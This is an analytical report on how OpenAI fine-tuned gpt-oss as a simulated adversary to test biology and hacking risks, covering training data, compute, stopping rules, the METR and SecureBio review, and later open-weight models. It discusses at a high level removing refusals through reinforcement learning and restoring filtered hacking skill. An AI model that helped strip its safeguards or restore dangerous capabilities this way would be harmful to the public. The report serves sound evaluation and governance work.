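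The documents also do not state how much the training data overlapped with the tests. ProtocolQA and the synthetic data both start from publicly available protocols, so the same protocol could appear in both. Gryphon Scientific helped create both the tacit-knowledge training data and two of the tests. OpenAI describes the tacit-knowledge test as uncontaminated because it was unpublished. That makes the questions unlikely to have been in the pre-training data, but it does not show how closely the Gryphon training data resembled them.

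Overlap between training data and test questions usually inflates a score, because the model can recall answers it has seen. This doesn't weaken an upper-bound claim, since the model's real ability would be lower than its score. The fine-tuned model got about 30 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions right and would have needed about 58 to match the 54% expert baseline. If it had remembered five of its correct answers, its skill would account for only about 25, which is even further below the baseline.

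Too little data has the opposite effect, leaving the model weaker than an adversary could make it and the published score falsely low. A developer that wants an upper bound should therefore normally keep training questions that may be too close to the test, even though doing so would spoil an ordinary benchmark result.

Overlap can still mislead a developer if memorised answers raise a score, because the developer may believe that its data taught the skill well and that little improvement remains. The gpt-oss results give no sign of this. The biology data added 1.1 points on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not online, and 2.6 on ProtocolQA. Each test has so few questions that the difference could easily be chance.

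### Compute

Wallace and colleagues imagine an adversary with a large computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million.

Converting the budget into computing time requires a price per GPU-hour. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (August 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz put the cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices. OpenAI reports that this training took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, so his estimate implies a price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. The table shows how much computing time the adversary could buy and how that compares with the 2.1 million hours.

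| Budget | GPU-hours at $4 | Share of original training | GPU-hours at $2 | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 250,000 | 12% | 500,000 | 24% |
| $5 million | 1.25 million | 60% | 2.5 million | 119% |
| $10 million | 2.5 million | 119% | 5 million | 238% |

The phrase thus covers a twentyfold range, from an adversary who could buy about an eighth of the computing time used to train the original model to one who could buy more than twice that training time.

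The upper part of the range fits poorly with another assumption in the paper, that the adversary lacks the expertise and compute to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Mowshowitz estimates that the compute for training gpt-oss cost a seven-figure sum. The two assumptions are compatible if the budget is near $1 million, or if expertise is the real obstacle. A new project would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments. Mowshowitz passes on an estimate by OpenAI's o3 model of $13 million for all of this, which would exceed a seven-figure budget.

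None of these figures describes what OpenAI spent. Wallace and colleagues do not say that their own runs cost a similar amount, though their statement that they "simulate" this adversary could be read that way. Outside reviewers had asked for clearer assumptions about the resources of less well-funded attackers. In an appendix to the card, OpenAI says that it added language on this to the paper and left cost estimates for later.

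If the biology run took 20,000 GPU-hours, it would have cost $40,000 to $80,000, and even an adversary with $1 million could have spent at least 12 times as much. If it took 500,000 GPU-hours, the same adversary could at best have matched it. The published scores fit both figures equally well.

OpenAI's expertise partly offsets this uncertainty. It used the same reinforcement learning system as for its own reasoning models, and it says it checked the training settings with internal researchers and changed them where necessary. An adversary with more chips but worse training methods might well produce a weaker model. More compute would also have helped only a little in the hacking run, because the model would have had to keep practising on the same 264 challenges. The argument about compute is weaker for biology, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much material the model had left to learn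 from.

### Stopping

Wallace and colleagues used early stopping for the hacking run. The developer periodically tests the model during training on a validation set, which consists of tasks kept out of training. When the score stops improving, the developer ends the run or goes back to the version that scored best. The validation set was Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking challenges, excluding a few challenges that also appeared in OpenAI's other sets.

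This stopping rule suits an upper-bound claim better than a fixed budget would. If the Cybench score had levelled off, more training with the same data and settings would probably have added little. It might even have made the model worse, because a model trained too long on a small dataset can learn the quirks of that data and lose some general skill.

But the paper does not report how often the researchers tested the model, how long they waited for an improvement, or whether this rule ended the run. Scores on a small set of difficult tasks also vary by chance, so a run can stop during a temporary dip.

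Even if OpenAI was right to stop training early, better data might still have helped. A model that has stopped improving on a small set of challenges may still learn a great deal from a larger one. OpenAI's other attempts to raise the hacking score do not show whether data was the limit, because supervised training, which added little, used challenges from the same collection, and best-of-k sampling used no new ones. To test this, OpenAI could have trained one copy of the model on half of the 264 challenges and another on all of them. If the second copy had done much better, adding more challenges to the full set would probably have helped as well.

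For biology, Wallace and colleagues give no stopping rule in the text and mention no validation set. They include a graph of how scores changed during the run, with a horizontal axis described in the caption as linear in the number of training steps. The compute used in each step depends on how many questions the model attempts, how many times it attempts each one, and how long it reasons and browses before answering, so a reader would need all three figures to convert steps into GPU-hours.

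The caption's example is the long-form test, where most of the gain came from removing refusals. The curve for this test therefore mainly reflects the model learning to comply, and even a clear plateau would not show that the model had stopped improving at debugging protocols. A curve of ProtocolQA scores against GPU-hours would be the most useful.

### How fine-tuning can miss an ability

Even with complete figures for data, compute and stopping, outsiders would still have some doubt about how far an adversary might beat the developer's score. Researchers' experiments training gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to play chess show one reason.

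The researchers took positions from several thousand games and asked the model for the next move. They presented the game so far in two ways that contained the same information. One was a single block of standard chess notation, and the other was a move-by-move conversation, with one player's moves as the user's messages and the other's as the model's replies. They mainly measured how often the model chose an illegal move.

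Before fine-tuning, small changes in the wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Among prompts that almost always produced a recognizable chess move, legal or not, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt. The copies given the game as a single block became very similar to one another, whatever the wording of their instructions, but those given it as a conversation still made clearly more illegal moves.

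No fine-tuned copy played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that completes text rather than holding conversations. That model's illegal-move rate was about 0.25% or less without any fine-tuning.

A developer that had tried only the conversation format could have reported its dataset, its compute and a flat training curve, and still have missed much of the model's ability. An adversary could have done better with the same data and compute by changing the format. To judge this risk, an outsider needs to know how many formats and training recipes the developer tried.

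Other researchers doubted that the result was general. The copies might have needed more training or a different learning rate, and with only one run for each set-up, the result could have been bad luck. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might also have changed only a small part of the model. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a lot of chess in standard notation, which could make it unusually sensitive to a change of format. But a poor learning rate or an unlucky run would carry much the same lesson for an upper-bound claim, because the total number of examples or GPU-hours would not reveal those faults either.

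The experiments are more of a warning about gpt-oss than evidence against OpenAI's result. In the card, OpenAI says that developers must use its "harmony" chat format properly to get the best out of gpt-oss, for example by removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Mowshowitz noted reports that many early users had set the models up wrongly. OpenAI designed the format, so it is unlikely to have made such basic mistakes, and a model that reasons at length can restate a problem for itself before answering. But it is less clear that anyone knows the best way to present a flawed laboratory protocol to a model.

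### "Upper bound" and "lower bound"

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Besides the limited data, they mention their simple scaffolds and the lack of further pre-training. An adversary could add specialist hacking software, combine several models, or have another model pick the best of many answers. They do not estimate how many points such improvements might add.

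The adversary OpenAI describes could probably make most of them. The tests therefore represent one serious attempt by such an adversary, and other attempts might succeed where that one failed.

In the card, OpenAI says its biology tests measure "upper-bound capabilities" but its hacking results are likely "lower bounds". The second phrase is part of a standard warning, which OpenAI introduces with "as always". But the warning directly follows the score of the copy that OpenAI fine-tuned for hacking, so readers have no reason to think it applies only to the ordinary model.

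Both phrases can be true, because a lower bound on the model's full capability can be an upper bound on what less skilled people could get out of it. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has, and that this helps them estimate the "upper bound" on the risk from novices.

That is a reasonable claim about novices working alone, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology does concern help for novices. But the claim is a weaker guide to what happens after an open-weight release, because a skilled group could fine-tune the model and post the result for novices to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned and shared versions of other open models that no longer refuse requests. The relevant comparison is therefore between OpenAI and the most capable group that might share its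 work, and the missing figures on data and compute matter a great deal for that comparison.

OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by stating the bound in full, for example that it did not expect an adversary with $1 million and a given level of skill to raise the ProtocolQA score above some number within a year. Outsiders could then have disputed the number or tried to exceed it.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish?

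Wallace and colleagues recognise that a paper about making a model dangerous could help someone else do it. They argue that the benefits of openness outweigh this concern because they share only "high-level details", such as their use of reinforcement learning to remove refusals. They also kept the fine-tuned weights private. They do not say that they left out any particular figure for safety reasons, so it is unclear why they do not report how much compute they used.

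As a reason for withholding the training material itself, the argument is strong. It is much weaker for most of the other omissions:

| Detail left out | Help to an attacker | Help to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Biology training examples | High: ready-made training material | Shows the quality of the data |
| Reward design and training settings | Moderate: saves trial and error | Shows the quality of the recipe |
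| Number of examples from each source | Low | Shows whether the data were plentiful |
| GPU-hours and number of runs | Low | Allows comparison with an adversary's budget |
| Stopping rule for biology | Low | Shows why training ended |
| Checks for overlap with the tests | None | Shows whether scores are inflated |

An attacker who learned that OpenAI had used 5,000 flawed protocols would still have to produce their own. The paper already offers more practical help than that number would, because it identifies the public datasets, explains how to make synthetic errors with another model, and reports that training with a browser is worthwhile. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has also published a guide to fine-tuning gpt-oss.

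OpenAI published the number of hacking challenges and the GPU-hours used to train the original model, which suggests that it does not regard such totals as dangerous in themselves. Biology may deserve more caution than hacking, but a count of examples does not disclose any biological information.

Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing the total cost would show that an attack is cheap. If OpenAI had pushed gpt-oss past the High threshold for $30,000, publishing that figure might encourage people to try. But OpenAI reported that its training did not reach the threshold, so an attacker would mainly learn how much spending had not been enough. A score curve that was still rising at the end would be more awkward to publish, because attackers could infer that more training might raise scores further, and readers could infer that the upper-bound claim was weak. In that case, it would be better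 to keep training before deciding whether to release the weights.

OpenAI may also have withheld its compute figures for commercial reasons, because competitors might learn something from the size and cost of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI does not give this reason in either document, and a range such as "between 10,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours" would reveal little while still letting readers compare the compute used with the adversary's budget.

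OpenAI could show the examples, rewards and settings to an outside body instead of publishing them, and then publish that body's attestation, as the STREAM standard allows. The attestation would be most useful if the body also saw the compute figures and the full training curves, and said whether it thought more training would have helped.

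## August 2025 to 2026: outside experts review the gpt-oss fine-tuning

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI showed three outside reviewers some details it left out of its publications. They made 22 recommendations about the malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI acted on 11. Because of the review, OpenAI trained the model on data closer to the test that mattered most and built a new test of protocol debugging. The review did not establish what score would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI told METR, one of the reviewers, that it had set its thresholds in advance, but did not share the thresholds.

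### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a co-author of several papers on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says in the model card that it engaged them to "independently review and validate" its method. METR describes a narrower job in the account it published on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. It examined how OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level, and it suggested improvements. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it reports no tests of its own.

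OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and details of the scaffolding. It also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The draft's results and the transcripts that METR received came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had been given the same kind of training.

Starting with o4-mini let the reviewers influence the recipe before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. The substitution was reasonable for that purpose, since Wallace and colleagues found that the two models score about the same on general and biological tests. It was less useful for finding faults in the final experiment. METR had judged most of o1's failures to be spurious, and the faults behind such failures can be specific to one model, so the reviewers could not tell from o4-mini's transcripts which of gpt-oss's failures were easy to fix.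 METR does not mention receiving any transcripts from gpt-oss.

OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data. A company preparing a release needs a deadline, but someone who has downloaded the weights does not have one. Wallace and colleagues say that data for frontier capabilities needs careful curation by experts, and a large new dataset could easily take longer than the limit allowed. The time limit therefore excluded some of the improvements that a patient adversary would be most likely to make.

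### What METR asked for

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Its table shows how many it considers OpenAI to have implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
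| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

In the text of the same post, METR writes that OpenAI reported incorporating nine of the 17 recommendations. The extra one is probably the urgent request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed.

The overall totals are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five between them. But OpenAI counts 12 urgent recommendations and METR counts only six of its own as urgent, which leaves six for the other two reviewers, one more than they made in total. OpenAI also says in the card that it acted on 11 recommendations, but its appendix lists ten. The company may have merged similar suggestions in one place and counted them separately in another.

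METR's urgent requests, and OpenAI's responses, were as follows:

| Request | Response | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all models | The test |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors | The training |
| Show how scores grow with more computing at test time | Published plots | The analysis |
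| State the compute, expertise and data that low-resource attackers would have | Described the adversary in the paper | The reporting |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores for a copy with anti-refusal training alone | The reporting |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but not the criteria | The reporting, in part |

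The request for new training data strengthened the upper-bound claim most. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important to the risk rating, and OpenAI's recipe had lacked data close enough to it. The ProtocolQA score rose only slightly, so an obvious improvement suggested by a competent outsider had not brought the model near the expert baseline. OpenAI's card says the purpose of this training was "to confirm no harmful uplift", which is an odd description because an evaluator doing elicitation should try to produce as much uplift as possible.

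The review also led OpenAI to build TroubleshootingBench. Without that benchmark, ProtocolQA would have been the only evidence that gpt-oss was worse than experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI also ran a best-of-k experiment in hacking and checked the training settings in response to reviewers' recommendations.

OpenAI says it also moved to the latest version of SecureBio's virology test. In the card's appendix, it describes this version as a final set of 322 questions, but in the results section it describes 350. Wallace and colleagues used a text-only set of 101. The card doesn't make clear which version produced its virology scores.

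The plots only partly meet METR's request. METR credits OpenAI with a plot for one test, though the paper also has two plots for hacking. The biology plot covers the tacit-knowledge test. There is no plot for ProtocolQA, where OpenAI could have plotted how often the model found the error at least once in 10 or 100 attempts.

The request about low-resource attackers was also only partly met, although METR marks it as implemented. The paper's adversary has a seven-figure budget, which few people would call low-resource. METR adds that nobody asked it to consider an actor with more resources than that, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the new weights. The start-up need not intend any harm, and people with far fewer resources could build on its work. This is one of the more plausible ways for an open-weight model to become dangerous.

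### The recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations. These probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several answers and selects the best, to every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested such scaffolding elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything. The method helped only slightly in the hacking evaluations, which supports OpenAI's view. But those results provide little evidence about biology, where the model failed in different ways.

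Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA provided a signal that no other test did, and that larger changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The choice was important because, of the four biology tests METR counted, ProtocolQA was the only one on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A reviewer who thought ProtocolQA measured real danger poorly could reasonably have doubted o3's rating too, and OpenAI used o3 as a point of comparison for gpt-oss.

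In the remaining recommendation, a reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how much gpt-oss would add for an attacker who put most questions to a stronger closed model and used gpt-oss only when that model refused. OpenAI declined because closed models refuse almost none of the harmless proxy questions, so the estimate would be a poor guide to real malicious tasks. That reason holds for the proxy questions, but OpenAI acknowledged one exception, apparently the long-form questions it had written with Gryphon Scientific, and it could have made the estimate on those.

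OpenAI turned down eight other recommendations. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes them, except that METR calls one a low-priority mitigation. METR's table shows that at least two concerned elicitation. Details of the elicitation recommendations would be particularly useful, because they were outside experts' ideas for getting the model to show more of its capabilities, and OpenAI did not carry them out. If they are too dangerous to publish, METR could say in general terms how much difference it expected them to make.

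### The thresholds nobody outside OpenAI has seen

METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI responded that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, safeguards and other considerations. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning ones recorded before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for recording them.

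The two answers are compatible, since a company can set thresholds and still let other evidence influence its decision. But an outsider cannot use them to calculate T − S, the margin between the threshold (T) and OpenAI's score (S). The reviewers could help OpenAI raise S but could not say how far it still was from T.

The published baselines only partly fill the gap, because OpenAI does not say how it combines the tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat most experts on two of the four main biology tests and fell short on the two protocol tests. It was clearly below the High threshold if a model must match strong experts on all four tests, but it had already crossed the threshold if any two are enough. OpenAI's emphasis on protocol debugging suggests that it used a rule closer to the stricter one.

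It is also unclear how early OpenAI could have set some of the thresholds. It built TroubleshootingBench in response to the review, so it cannot have recorded a threshold for that test before the review began, though it might still have set one before seeing any model's score. METR would prefer that developers publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model, but it recognises that new tests make this difficult. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share the updates with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could have shared its updates with METR without publishing them, since METR was already bound to keep OpenAI's information confidential.

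METR complained only about clarity. Its mandate was to judge whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear and whether OpenAI had elicited the evidence properly, not whether the reasons were good.

### What OpenAI removed from METR's account

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says that this process did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between an earlier draft of the fine-tuning paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

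METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, and rules that keep drafts private are common. Unfortunately, the removed passage concerned the one urgent request that METR considers only partly met, and readers cannot learn whether the draft was more specific about the thresholds than the final paper. They also have to take METR's word that the passage made no difference to its conclusions. Readers have some reason to trust METR on this, since OpenAI evidently did not use its right of approval to remove the remaining criticism of the company.

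### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. According to the model card, SecureBio used fixed sets of questions, long-form biological design tasks, "agent-based fragment and screening challenges" and manual red-teaming. OpenAI gives the result in one sentence, saying that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 did without fine-tuning, but remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

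The paper gives a less comfortable comparison. Wallace and colleagues ran four automated tests together with SecureBio, and report that on average the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed similarly to o3. These are the scores in per cent that Wallace and colleagues give for each test:

| Model | Virology troubleshooting | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | "World-class" biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
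| gpt-oss, after anti-refusal training | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| With browsing as well | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| With biology data as well | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, without refusals, with browsing | Not given | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

On the three tests with a score for o3, the fully trained gpt-oss averages 50.1% and o3 averages 50.4%. gpt-oss did better on human pathogens, and o3 did better on the "world-class" test, which consists of 70 open questions that only a few experts could answer. The card's verdict can still be right, because SecureBio's manual testing may have revealed weaknesses that the automated tests missed. OpenAI published no scores for the manual testing.

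A tie with o3 weakens OpenAI's use of that model as a reference point. If the two are about equally capable, gpt-oss has no more safety margin than o3, and its rating is only as reliable as o3's.

Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service, apparently runs the Chinese model R1 with a browser, so its scores show roughly what R1 could do with web access. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points ahead of it. The scores in the table give a lead of about 4 points without the virology test and about 1 point with it. OpenAI says in the card that the browsing set-up used for R1 introduced some uncertainty.

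The gpt-oss rows also give some evidence of how good the fine-tuning was. Adding the specialist biology data left three of the four scores slightly lower and raised the other by 0.3 points. The model scored highest on virology before it had either browsing or biology data. The six-point decline could be chance, because the test has only 101 questions. But it would be a mistake to treat the most heavily trained copy as the upper bound on this test, because an adversary could use the copy that scored best.

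Either the model had little left to learn, or OpenAI's data contained too little on virology and pathogens to help with SecureBio's tests. The reviewers had a description of the data that might have helped them judge which explanation is more likely, but METR does not discuss these results in its account.

SecureBio has since published its own account of testing a later OpenAI model, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The report says that OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full capabilities while SecureBio kept control of the methodology, and it refers readers to a full report for the methods. A similar report on gpt-oss could have explained why OpenAI's two documents rank gpt-oss differently against o3.

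### What the public can conclude from a confidential review

The case for this kind of review is that the reviewers could examine material that OpenAI had a good reason not to publish. METR could read the description of the training data, notice that it lacked material close to ProtocolQA, and have OpenAI fix the problem before the release, which publishing everything afterwards would not have allowed. OpenAI also asked METR and the other reviewers for ideas that its own team might have missed. Those ideas added little to the scores, which made it somewhat less likely that a large improvement was easy to find.

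The public can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI ran a serious experiment and that experts improved it, but it is much less clear whether the experts thought it was sufficient. METR confirms that it received details of the data, but does not say whether there were enough examples or whether they were good. It also does not mention the GPU-hours, the training curves or why the biology run ended. METR's post therefore does not vouch for the rigour of the elicitation, which a third party would do under STREAM.

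METR's follow-up check was also limited because it relied on the published paper. Any careful reader could have made the same check of whether OpenAI had carried out the urgent recommendations. METR used its private access in forming its advice, but does not report using it to verify the final runs on gpt-oss.

*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* takes a similar view from outside the review. The post praises OpenAI for seeking expert feedback and reports no sign that it picked sympathetic reviewers. It says the experts were probably mostly happy with the evaluations once OpenAI had adopted their recommendations, but that their view of the overall result is unclear. It argues that OpenAI's tests do not rule out High. It gives a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, fit the description of High in biology, and 35% for o3. It calls the elicitation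 reasonable for a low or moderate effort that did not involve much research into new ways of eliciting biological capabilities.

These percentages are one person's estimates, and the post tentatively supports the release. Still, they show how much an informed reader can doubt OpenAI's conclusion even after reading about the review. The public would have learned more from a short statement by each reviewer on whether it agreed with the rating, and how confident it was, than from the count of recommendations.

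Two commenters on the post question the tests. One says that gpt-oss does much worse on private or unusual benchmarks than on well-known ones, sometimes worse than far smaller Qwen models, and so poses almost no risk. Another, who has worked in a laboratory, points out that making a weapon takes manual skills that are hard to write down, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and that existing tests cover only some of what is needed. Both may be right, in which case the scores would be a poor guide to real danger however well OpenAI had trained the model.

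### Peer review and attempts to repeat the work

The fine-tuning paper also passed peer review, and Wallace and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026. Acceptance means the conference considered the research worth publishing, but not necessarily that it judged gpt-oss to be below High or that anyone obtained the missing figures on data, compute or stopping.

A leak also disrupted the review process that year. ICLR (2025) reports that on 27 November 2025 it learned that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was circulating. The next day it found that someone had posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. The organisers froze public comments, restored the reviews to an earlier state and assigned new area chairs, who oversee the decisions on papers. Restoring the reviews presumably erased any changes that reviewers had made in response to authors' answers, so the final reviews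 of ICLR 2026 papers in general are a weaker guide than usual to whether those answers satisfied the reviewers.

Outsiders can also check the claim by testing gpt-oss themselves, because its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists greater scope for open research and testing as one advantage of open-weight models. But no outside group appears to have published a replication of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning on the released gpt-oss.

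The closest outside work concerns ordinary benchmarks. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, OpenAI had not disclosed which tools gpt-oss-20b used in its published evaluations, or the software that connected the model to those tools. Mavrin, an outsider, ran the model without defining any tools and found that it still tried to call some, using names and formats it had learned in training. Mavrin used these to rebuild the set-up and reproduce the scores. Outsiders can therefore recover some missing details from the weights, but the size of a training set or the length of a run is much harder to infer that way.

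The hacking run would be easier to repeat than the biology run, because its training challenges and validation set came from public sources. For biology, a researcher could follow the public part of the method but would lack OpenAI's internal datasets and its training system. A low score from such an attempt would therefore prove little, but if a single copy of gpt-oss matched the experts at protocol debugging, that would show that OpenAI's result was not an upper bound.

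Researchers have good reasons to hesitate to try, because they would be building a model that might help someone make a weapon, and publishing a success could encourage others. They could more safely train gpt-oss on increasing amounts of harmless laboratory protocols and report how quickly its debugging improves. The results would help outsiders estimate whether OpenAI had used enough data.

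## Late 2025 to December 2026: what developers have reported about fine-tuning their newer models

After gpt-oss, OpenAI rated more of its closed models High or Critical in dangerous fields, and at those levels it no longer had to show that the models lacked the ability. It still claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Its evidence on biology includes tests of a helpful-only copy. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on safeguards as developers of closed models can. Moonshot, one such developer, tried to limit misuse by removing hacking material from its model's training, but its own scores suggest that an attacker could gain by training the model on such material.

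The table compares some of the newer releases with gpt-oss.

| Release | Weights | What the developer reports about training and elicitation | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | Fine-tuned copies for biology and hacking; near-final checkpoint; 264 hacking challenges; early stopping for hacking | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Closed | Benchmark results that partly depend on internal testing frameworks | The UK AI Security Institute tested how Mythos 5 behaves in safety research |
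| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Closed | Scaffolding and prompting; a helpful-only copy for some biology tests | SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute ran tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Open | No cyberattack material in training | British and American institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Open | Users can customise the model with their own data | Independent leaderboards ran some tests of office work |

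The gpt-oss documents are still a useful standard for the others, although their scores are not all comparable with one another. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the model card's scores are for the release version, whereas their own are for a near-final checkpoint.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking material

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities as fears grew that autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot did this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

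The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor by 48 points, down from 57.5, so most of its hacking ability evidently came from something other than the removed material. The most likely source is general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to preserve.

An upper-bound claim has to allow for scores above 81%, because anyone with the weights can try to supply the missing training. If Moonshot had set a danger threshold of 85%, the model would be four points below it, which is less than half the difference that removing the material made to the score. The two scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover that difference, or whether fine-tuning could recover all of it. A model may learn a subject more thoroughly when the material appears throughout training than when it is added in a short run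 at the end.

In biology, researchers have found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes a model resistant to adversarial fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Hacking ability may be easier to restore. A model trained without material on a pathogen lacks facts it cannot work out, whereas a model that is good at programming can learn a good deal about breaking into software through practice. The gpt-oss experiment is weak evidence against this, since training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved that model, but K3.1 Pro has a known gap that training could fill.

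Moonshot is unusually well placed to measure this because it already has the material it removed. It could fine-tune copies of the model on 1%, 10% and all of that material, and plot the hacking score for each. If the score returned to 90% after training on a small fraction of the data, the removal would offer little protection against anyone able to collect similar material. If training on all of it raised the score by only two or three points, Moonshot would have good evidence that the protection lasts, though it would still have to consider attackers with better material than its own.

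The answer matters because outside tests suggest that the previous model, Kimi K3, can sometimes carry out a long cyberattack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

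The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directed it to. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate is very uncertain. If the rate were 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker would need seven tries for a better than even chance of success and 22 for a 90% chance. Even without the hacking material, K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor on Moonshot's test, so it would probably also do better on the simulated network.

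### Ergo and other open models

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and other long tasks, on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) says one reason to use the model is that users are free to customise it with their own data. An attacker could use the same freedom to train it on hacking.

Amazon's benchmark results also help to show how close open models have come to a closed model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra. These are some of the scores:

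| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's AI software-engineering test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's "ultra long horizon" test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 |

Both open models scored higher than Astra on DeepSWE but far lower on the test of very long tasks, where Amazon kept the task data out of training. None of these tests measures hacking, but the long-task result is relevant because Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to weakness at long computer tasks. The best way to make Ergo or K3.1 Pro more dangerous might be to reduce that weakness, through training or a better scaffold. A fine-tuning test that used only short hacking puzzles would not detect that improvement.

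Amazon has tested earlier models for severe risks. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite in three domains, including offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Amazon describes automated benchmarks and red-teaming, and says it works with specialised firms and academics on the weapons domain. To learn what an attacker could add by training an open-weight model, Amazon would also need to fine-tune the model in its tests.

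How strong a fine-tuning run has to be also depends on which adversaries the developer considers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers state and non-state actors of both high and low skill, and sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic plan. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a narrower set of adversaries, who lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. A developer that considers state actors would find it very hard to match their best effort at fine-tuning. It might instead argue that a state with those resources would gain little from the released model.

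### What a High rating changes

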